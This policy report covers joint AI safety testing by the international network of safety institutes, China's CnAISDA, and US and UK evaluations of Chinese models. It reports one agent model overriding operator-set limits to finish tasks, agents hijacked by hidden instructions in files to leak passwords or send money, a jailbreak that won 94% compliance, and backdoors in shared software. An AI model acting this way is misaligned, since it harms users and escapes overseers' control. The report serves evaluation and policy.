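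One model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score. Replies in other languages were usually a little less safe than those in English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Surprisingly, the models did worse on privacy in English than in several other languages.

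The automated judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Replies on which the judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response too readily because it included a warning. In one prompt, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested talking to a lawyer. The judge accepted this response because it was factual and included a caution, but the human marker rejected it because the model had in effect helped the user.

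People can also reasonably disagree about what is harmful. Canadian staff marked the Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and found that some prompts no longer made sense as tests. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that was illegal under another country's law was legal there. American and Chinese markers would disagree about much more, and they would need to settle those disagreements before anyone saw the scores.

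The International Network of AI Safety Institutes drew a similar lesson. Its members found room for interpretation even within a single language, despite detailed guides, and concluded that they should standardise the scoring criteria in advance. They also found that joint testing was more efficient when everyone used the same software and settings. This is good practice among allies, but rivals would have to agree on whose software to use.

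UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on cybersecurity. According to Adan and colleagues, France contributed a benchmark it had developed internally, while Japan and South Korea translated test material. The United States gave input on the analysis but has no recorded role in running the tests.

### July 2025: agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out tasks in several steps. All ten members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on cybersecurity. According to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), Japan was also a leader.

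For the fraud and leak tests, the members put together 156 tasks and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Most came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's staff wrote ten new ones on frauds such as phishing and impersonation. The agents used simulated tools, so they didn't move real money or send real emails.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent requests in which the agent opened a file containing hidden instructions to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. It passed if it did not follow them. In the remaining tasks, the user had overlooked a danger. For instance, the user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file without noticing that one contained a password. An agent failed if it refused an innocent request.

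Singapore ran two models as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller open one, and the report does not name either. The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages and the smaller one about 23%. Even the best results were well below those from the February exercise, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks were different.

A low pass rate in these tests is a poor measure of danger. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed because the agent could not do them properly. The Canadian team noticed the reverse in Farsi, where agents sometimes looked safer because they were worse at following the hidden instructions. It expected them to become less safe as their skills improved. South Korea's institute recommended reporting refusals separately, and France's thought a single pass rate across such different tasks was extremely difficult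 to interpret.

Two automated judges scored the agents this time. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than people on Mandarin. When an agent was told to move money out of stolen accounts, they classed the request as innocent.

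The human scores also seem unreliable. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained hidden instructions. Kenya's team recorded that the larger model passed all thirteen in Swahili and the smaller one passed none. Japan's team scored both models on the same thirteen tasks in English and Japanese, and neither passed more than 31% in either language. Language and faulty translations may explain part of the gap between 100% and 31%, but its size also suggests that the two teams interpreted a pass differently.

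Even the English results vary within the report. The Canadian, South Korean and French teams put the larger model's overall pass rate at 57.1%, 59.5% and 60% respectively, without explaining the differences. They may have handled unscorable tasks differently. The variation is small, and these institutes are friendly and discussed their marking throughout, but rivals would be quicker to suspect a motive behind such differences.

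### Three institutes run the same cyber tasks

The cybersecurity tests differed in that the agents also ran outside Singapore's platform. UK AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office each ran the tests, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. They used two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, and two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 professional-level hacking puzzles) and the easier Intercode (79 puzzles). In each puzzle, the agent must find a hidden string of text.

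The institutes first ran the same baseline test to check that their set-ups matched. They gave the agents ten attempts at each puzzle, the same tools, the same temperature and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. Each institute then varied a different factor. The two imaginary institutes with scores of 60% and 66% ought to do something similar.

The choice of benchmark affected the results most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 67.5% of Intercode attempts and 10.5% of Cybench attempts. A government that saw only the Intercode result would consider the model a capable hacker, but would probably stop worrying if it saw only the Cybench result.

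Changing the prompt had a smaller effect. When the testers told Model E to reason through each problem, its Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, a drop nearly as large as the gap in the example above. But a statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect from the prompt, so this drop may well have been due to chance.

Temperature had a clearer effect, but only on one model. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings, while Model F's barely changed. The testers suspected that other settings had already limited how random Model F could be. (The report's closing list of findings names Model F as the one that got worse, apparently by mistake.) Two institutes could in good faith reach quite different views of Model E if they tested it at different temperatures.

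The testers also checked how much luck affected the results. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, a model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. Five attempts were about enough, since the next five added little certainty. This variation is a good reason to distrust single runs, and Singapore's fraud and leak tests used only one run for each model and language.

Some of the failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another puzzle every time because the practice computer could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 40% of Model F's failures on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. Many of the puzzles were still solvable, but the scores probably understate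 what the models could do. The testers found these problems by reading transcripts, so a partner who saw only the scores could not have detected them and would have had to take the result on trust.

The United States did not take part in this exercise, but CAISI had written the agent software and the version of Cybench that the participants used. CAISI's code was public, so they could use it without an American present. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources also lists the United States among the attendees at a July 2025 meeting of the network's directors, held alongside a machine learning conference. Kenya, which had written tasks for the exercise, is not on that list.

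### Who ran the models

The exercises depended on contributions from many countries, but the members did not share control evenly. Adan and colleagues coded 29 roles from the published reports, one for each member in each exercise. There were ten members and three exercises, but the United States was absent from the third. The coding recorded which members designed the tests, which ran the models and which worked on results that another institute had produced.

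An institute can influence a joint test by contributing content, such as tasks, translations or language skills, or by setting the framework, which means deciding what counts as harm, how to score replies and how to analyse the results. Kenya contributed content when it wrote its fraud tasks. Singapore set the framework, because those tasks ran on Singapore's platform and under its scoring system.

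| Member | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya's role grew from marking Swahili replies in the second exercise to writing new tasks in the third, but it still worked on outputs that Singapore produced. Canada is a rich country with a well-funded institute, so money alone does not explain the pattern.

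Adan and colleagues admit that their coding has limits. They worked from published reports, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' and may omit some test runs. For the pilot, they had effectively no information on the seven members that did not lead. The records also cannot show whether an institute wanted a bigger role. Canada may have preferred to contribute its linguists, and having one institute run everything is often the quickest way to get comparable results.

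They also argue that the automated judges worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control. The evidence is mixed. Hindi was among the worst languages in the third exercise, but Singapore's own staff analysed it. In the second exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leaders. A shortage of training data is probably a simpler explanation for the judges' poor performance in Telugu and Swahili. The point about control does not depend on this argument, since a participant that cannot change the scoring system cannot fix it when it fails.

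### What this would mean for a rival that joined

A newcomer to the network would most naturally start as Kenya did, by contributing language skills and a few tasks of its own. This would be awkward for a rival state. China, for example, could improve the Mandarin tests, which Australia's institute handled in the third exercise, but someone else would run and score them, and China could not independently check that the run had gone as described. Kenya presumably trusts Singapore to report its runs honestly, but a rival would want to check them itself.

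Adan and colleagues suggest conditions that would change this. Each participant would lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring. It would get computing power and direct access to the models, without going through the leader's platform. It could publish separately and keep using the tools and data it had helped to build. Adan and colleagues had African institutes in mind, but the conditions also fit a rival power well. Existing members would find them uncomfortable, because if a rival led a category, the others would have to test their models against its idea of harm, at least for the length of an exercise.

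Spreading control has a drawback. The network's members found that a common platform made their work more efficient, and ten institutes with ten platforms would spend much of their time explaining small differences. The cybersecurity tests offer a compromise, in which the three institutes shared code and starting settings but each ran the models itself. Rivals could do the same with a published model, each on its own computers, and then exchange full transcripts. Each could repeat a run that looked wrong without needing access to the other's machines.

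That approach works because the members mostly used open-weight models and public benchmarks, which require little secrecy. The reports do not mention any developer lending an unreleased model. An exercise on biological weapons, or on a company's next model, would need secret tasks and private access. The institutes would also have to decide how much to reveal about their elicitation methods. Nothing the network has published shows how it would handle these problems, even among allies.

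The network's members hid which model earned which score in the second exercise and did not name the models in the third. A company or government can hardly use an anonymous score in a sales pitch or as grounds for a ban, so rivals might find it easier to take part on these terms. But outsiders cannot check the findings, and nobody can act on a serious weakness without knowing whose model has it. The network has no public rule for what a member should do if it finds such a weakness.

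Joining would also be of limited use if there were no new tests to take part in. Adan and colleagues found no further exercise published by October 2026, more than a year after the last one. The members have continued to meet, including in San Diego in December 2025, but the United States has not led a published exercise since the pilot.

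## China's safety association and foreign tests of Chinese models

When the institutes' network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports several explanations that observers offered in private. Chinese officials may have been slow to set up an institute because they had never created such a body. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

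China has since launched CnAISDA, which it presents abroad as its counterpart to the safety institutes, but it is still not a member. The American and British institutes have tested a series of Chinese models without Chinese participation. They can do this because many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights.

### How China built a counterpart

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, traces the idea of a Chinese institute to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some Chinese scientists and policy advisers wanted China to have one too. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of an AI safety supervision system, and over the following months groups in Beijing and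 Shanghai set up bodies that seemed to be competing to become China's institute. The government avoided choosing between them by endorsing a network of existing institutions.

CnAISDA has eight founding members. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation are academic. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are research institutes. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) work under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

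CCID was a surprising choice, because it had done little on AI. It coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and provides testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to handle administration, or to advocate for industrial growth among members more concerned with safety. The association's name reflects the same balance, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

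CnAISDA's relationship to the state is unclear. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who debated Yoshua Bengio in Paris, wrote that China had established it with government support. Singer and colleagues found this credible but could not tell which department had backed it. DigiChina saw no clear sign that it was a government office, though all its members are subject to state supervision.

CnAISDA had few resources of its own in mid-2025. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget, while UK AISI had started with £50 million a year and grown to more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's phone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its website was only in English, which suggests it was mainly addressing foreigners. Geopolitechs described the association as a loose network without a secretariat.

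CnAISDA does not test models, but several of its members do. One member, CAICT, evaluated 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers in 2025 and rated two of them high risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). One of CAICT's concerns, which British and American testers share, was how often the models helped people without professional skills produce complete attack code.

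### From the Paris launch to the Shanghai workshop

CnAISDA launched on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. It presented six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint. Under these, the United Nations would be the central platform for governance, while safety institutes would organise dialogue on common risks and share good practice. Scientists and governments would agree on red lines and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might cause a catastrophe. Leading AI countries would help others build platforms for safety testing. The proposals do not cover who would supply models for a joint test or who would control the results.

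Its best documented activity since then has been holding meetings. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door workshop on evaluation and standards at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, says more than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea. Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and argued that reproducible tests and open methods build trust.

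This was closer to a technical exchange than anything on the official programme in Paris. The participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards, which matters to any developer that sells abroad. But the hosts did not publish what the foreign participants said or report any agreement to run a test. It is also unclear whether any of the foreign participants worked for a safety institute.

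The state is also developing tests by other routes. That month, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If China completes its own benchmark before countries agree on a shared one, the split in standards that some Chinese experts feared in Paris becomes more likely.

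### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024, two months before CnAISDA's launch, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under the auspices of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry group. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies promised to assess models before releasing them, keep testing them afterwards and fix security problems promptly.

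The companies updated the commitments in July 2025 at a session that CnAISDA convened, and five more companies signed. They added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". The phrase may refer to catastrophic misuse, but it is vague enough to cover much else.

Singer and colleagues regard the original text as a Chinese version of the Seoul commitments. It reached many more Chinese developers than the Seoul text, which only three had signed. Foreign experts still have little to examine. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

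The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The count is a poor measure of whether companies kept their promises, because it goes back well before they made any and presumably includes many minor releases. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Still, it found that no major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control for a leading text model.

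Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies to register their models and pass a security assessment before releasing public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. According to Zhang and colleagues, companies must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values". The rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures.

In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, and Concordia AI published a framework with two levels of risk threshold for areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model approaches a "yellow line" adds protections and oversight before proceeding. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. Governments had agreed at Seoul to develop thresholds of this kind, so at least one Chinese institution could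 bring a detailed proposal to a joint discussion.

### China's own organisation

China is also building institutions in which it would be a founder. Beijing hopes to host the headquarters of the World AI Cooperation Organization. If it does, American experts would have to decide whether to join a body designed by a rival, as Chinese experts do now. China has an interest in influencing the rules, but developing countries that the institutes' network never invited also have reasons to join.

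It is unclear whether the organisation would have any role in testing models, but Chinese-led policy work does address testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which follows a report led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh the year before, sets out five areas for joint action. The first is coordinating safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and the second is coordinating verification so that others can check whether safety commitments have been carried out.

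The paper also compared 24 countries' readiness to govern advanced AI. Most did better on institutions and organisation than on technical evaluation and verification. If that is right, a shared testing programme would do more to address countries' weaknesses than another international organisation would.

### The arguments over admitting CnAISDA

Fu argues that CnAISDA is equivalent to the foreign institutes. Singer and colleagues argue more modestly that it is worth dealing with because, even if it adds no testing capacity, foreign institutes would know whom to approach in China. They also think its leading experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. In this respect, CnAISDA is closer to the institutes' original purpose than some newer bodies are. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

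The worldwide use of Chinese models is another reason to talk. CAISI reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A fault in those models affects people in every member state, and the developers who could fix it at the source are in China.

Some critics doubt that CnAISDA could contribute much to the network. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as an engagement platform that is not equipped for significant independent work. That description is fair, but it is a weak reason to exclude CnAISDA, since Canada is a full member of the network and has no documented model runs. CnAISDA's members could supply testers, as the network's existing members do.

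State control is a harder problem. All the institutes depend on governments, so official backing alone cannot disqualify one. A partner would need to know whether CnAISDA's experts could publish a result that embarrassed a Chinese company or ministry, and no public case settles this.

The security objections come mainly from Washington. Singer and colleagues report that American policymakers are wary of technical cooperation that might improve China's capabilities with both civilian and military uses, and that proposed legislation would restrict joint AI research. The Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, has put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign organisations. Just before the Paris summit, DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese participation to persist, especially because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had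 increased the sense of competition.

These concerns justify keeping sensitive work away from CnAISDA, but they are a weaker reason to refuse every exchange. The network's exercises mostly used published models and public questions. Singapore, one of the network's most active members, has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. UK AISI has approached Chinese organisations. An institute that objects to one CnAISDA member could work directly with another. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, had identified the most promising candidates before CnAISDA existed.

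### The new mandate of the American institute

Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute was the network's first chair and the natural body for CnAISDA to approach. Its founding director left soon after Trump took office in January 2025. The administration renamed the institute CAISI in June. The institute kept many of its functions, but its relationship with China changed.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to study China's most advanced models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their alignment with "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", which made part of the work explicitly political. It also told CAISI to assess how widely people use foreign AI.

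### Three kinds of claim about DeepSeek

The first result came in September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

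The security findings were more serious. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack agents with hidden instructions, as in the network's third exercise. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These results would concern a Chinese hospital using the model as much as an American one.

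CAISI's third set of findings concerned political content. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This may matter to a newspaper or a school choosing a model, but it is a different problem from a stolen password. CAISI listed it with the security results as one of the shortcomings.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then went well beyond these results, calling the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and saying it showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The only foreign models CAISI tested were DeepSeek's, so its results can show that a particular DeepSeek model is easy to hijack, but not that foreign AI in general is dangerous.

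### Later tests and the months of lag

CAISI again included political questions when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025. It asked the questions in four languages and recorded how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model's answers matched. The score was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower in Spanish and Arabic.

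For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the following spring, CAISI (2026) concentrated on how far China was behind. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then puts the models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

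To express this gap in months, CAISI looked for the first American model to reach a similar level. V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own published results, it roughly matched models only two months old. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the choice of benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

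To make the comparison fair, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that the model ran properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. But CAISI keeps PortBench private, so nobody at DeepSeek or in a Chinese institute can tell whether its tasks measure skill reasonably well.

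CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gave a more favourable account of a Chinese model's security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, it never refused in ten tasks where testers asked it to develop working attacks on real software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test.

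The safeguard comparisons have a limitation that CAISI partly acknowledges. It ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers, but tested the American ones through online services with the companies' filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might have given different results, so the comparison is more informative for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 than for someone who uses it through Z.ai. Even a good score offers limited reassurance about an open model, since users can remove its safeguards.

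Later that month the two institutes tested another Chinese model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights. On 41 tasks involving flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

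The institutes called these results preliminary because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. The simulated network also had no defenders. The two institutes, both members of the international network, appear to have jointly tested a Chinese model without Chinese involvement, since they described no role for Moonshot or CnAISDA.

| Chinese model | Results published | Capability | Political content |
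|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind overall | Not reported |
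| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a US model released about 6 months earlier | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, tested with UK AISI | July 2026 | Well behind the leading models on cyber tasks | Not reported |

GLM-5.3 followed in August. NIST called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

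### UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like the leading closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The testers used 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging in difficulty from no background in the field to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the two institutes agreed about that model. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind rather than five, but the two figures are compatible because CAISI's also covers mathematics, science, reasoning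 and software.

The results of the longer simulated attack were less clear. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model. This suggests that V4 Pro's lag on that test was longer than the headline range. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It also says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

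UK AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time to prepare. If an open model will match today's best closed ones within months, banks and hospitals have until then to repair their systems. Chinese banks and hospitals face the same deadline. Both open models in the analysis were Chinese, but it compares open models with closed ones and does not rank countries.

### How neutral are these tests?

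CAISI's capability tests use reasonably neutral methods. It describes its settings, gives margins of error and reports results that favour Chinese models. The main weakness is that CAISI picks the tasks alone and keeps some of them secret. UK AISI does the same, and a Chinese institute probably would too.

The political measure is different because the two governments want opposite results. CAISI marks a model down if its answers match the party's narratives, while Chinese regulators require models to uphold the party's values. Some of the questions have factual answers, and a government's requirement doesn't make a false answer true. But no shared scoring rule could satisfy both governments, so a joint test would have to leave this measure out.

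CAISI has recently left this measure out of its reports. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, protested in an August letter to Lutnick. He argued that the omission left a critical gap and pointed out that the Action Plan had specifically asked for this work. CAISI does not explain the change in its reports. The omission makes the reports easier for a Chinese expert to take seriously, but it does not change the mandate, and Khanna's letter shows that there is political pressure to bring the measure back.

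Khanna also cited press reports that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some model assessments, and asked Lutnick to justify this. He noted that one head of the institute was ousted in April after four days and that another resigned in July after three months. If the press reports are right, a foreign partner could not be sure of seeing the results of a joint test, even if the technical staff had run it carefully.

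The least neutral thing about CAISI's results is how people use them. An article in Just Security, an American website on national security law, cites five CAISI reports as evidence of the threat from Chinese models and argues that the United States should take "direct action to degrade China's AI developers". CAISI did not recommend this, but a Chinese developer asked to hand over an unreleased model would reasonably expect the findings to be used in such arguments.

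Estimates of how far Chinese models lag could be used similarly. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large an American lead would have to be to allow slower, safer development. None had a clear answer. She notes that evaluations over the past year consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people still described China as catching up or even winning. She concludes that fear of losing a race matters more than the measurements. If she is right, more precise joint tests might do little to reassure either side, though they could still help developers find faults.

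### China's response and the missing tests of American models

The Chinese government does not appear to have published a detailed response to CAISI's findings, and no Chinese state institute appears to have published a comparable evaluation of named American models.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety firm, has published an independent test of DeepSeek's version 4.1. It found the model much safer than earlier versions, but in some cases the model put finishing a task ahead of the limits its operators had set. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the state-run Global Times that these problems were common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek (*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*). The firm said DeepSeek's safety approached or matched that of leading closed models in several areas, but the newspaper did not name those models.

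Li also said that outside researchers have limited access to the internal workings of closed systems. Most leading American models are closed, which helps explain why American institutes have tested Chinese models more than Chinese institutes have tested American ones. CAISI ran American models with some of their safeguards disabled in its capability tests, and no Chinese institute is known to have that kind of access.

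One exception is gpt-oss, an American model in CAISI's first DeepSeek report. Its weights are public, so a Chinese institute could run CAISI's public benchmarks on it and on R1-0528 without anyone's permission, and CAISI could repeat the runs.

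## Which safety work rivals can share without helping each other compete

If an American and a Chinese institute both ran public benchmarks on gpt-oss and R1-0528, each would reveal little that the other could not find out alone. They would give away more by sharing private tests, lending unreleased models or studying attacks on real infrastructure together. Bucknall and 21 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, tried to sort technical safety work by how risky it is to share with a rival. All 22 list Western institutions, so a Chinese official might rate the risks differently.

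### Four risks and four kinds of work

They identify four risks:

- **Advancing capabilities everywhere.** Some safety techniques also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer.
- **Advancing the rival's capabilities in particular.** An exchange could let the other side catch up.
- **Exposing sensitive information.** The secrets may have nothing to do with how AI works. They could concern a power grid or a weapon.
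- **Giving a partner the chance to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse borrowed computers.

They assess four kinds of work for these risks: verification, protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (the computers and software that safety researchers use) and evaluations. The table gives their ratings and summarizes their reasons.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's in particular | Exposes sensitive information | Gives a partner the chance to do harm |
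|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it mostly confirms claims and does not improve models | Minimal: both sides can agree beforehand which properties to check | Minimal to moderate: building checks into hardware could reveal how that hardware works | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor to fake compliance, but open development makes backdoors easier to find |
| Protocols | Minimal: the writers set down existing knowledge | Minimal: both sides can keep to what they already know | Minimal: they can leave out security-sensitive subjects | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states sometimes use standards to promote their own interests |
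| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help developers a little | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use shared tools on its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe the national systems they build on | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: elicitation techniques help developers, but far less than dedicated work on capabilities | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn how to draw out a model's best performance | Moderate: tests involving weapons or cyberattacks require specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a shared benchmark offers little opportunity, but access to a model offers more |

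Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. None of their ratings is higher than moderate, and they don't recommend avoiding the two harder areas. They don't define the steps on their scale or weigh the benefits of cooperation, so a government can use the table to see where to be careful, but not to decide whether an exchange is worthwhile.

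Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the parties can limit what they learn. An investigator trying to discover what data a developer trained a model on may find something valuable, but one who just checks the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset learns only whether the claim is true. Similarly, two states could develop a way to confirm how much computing power a company used in training without learning how to train a better model.

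The choice of method still affects how much rivals reveal to each other. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, can reveal properties that the developer did not know about, though it is still far too limited for today's language models.

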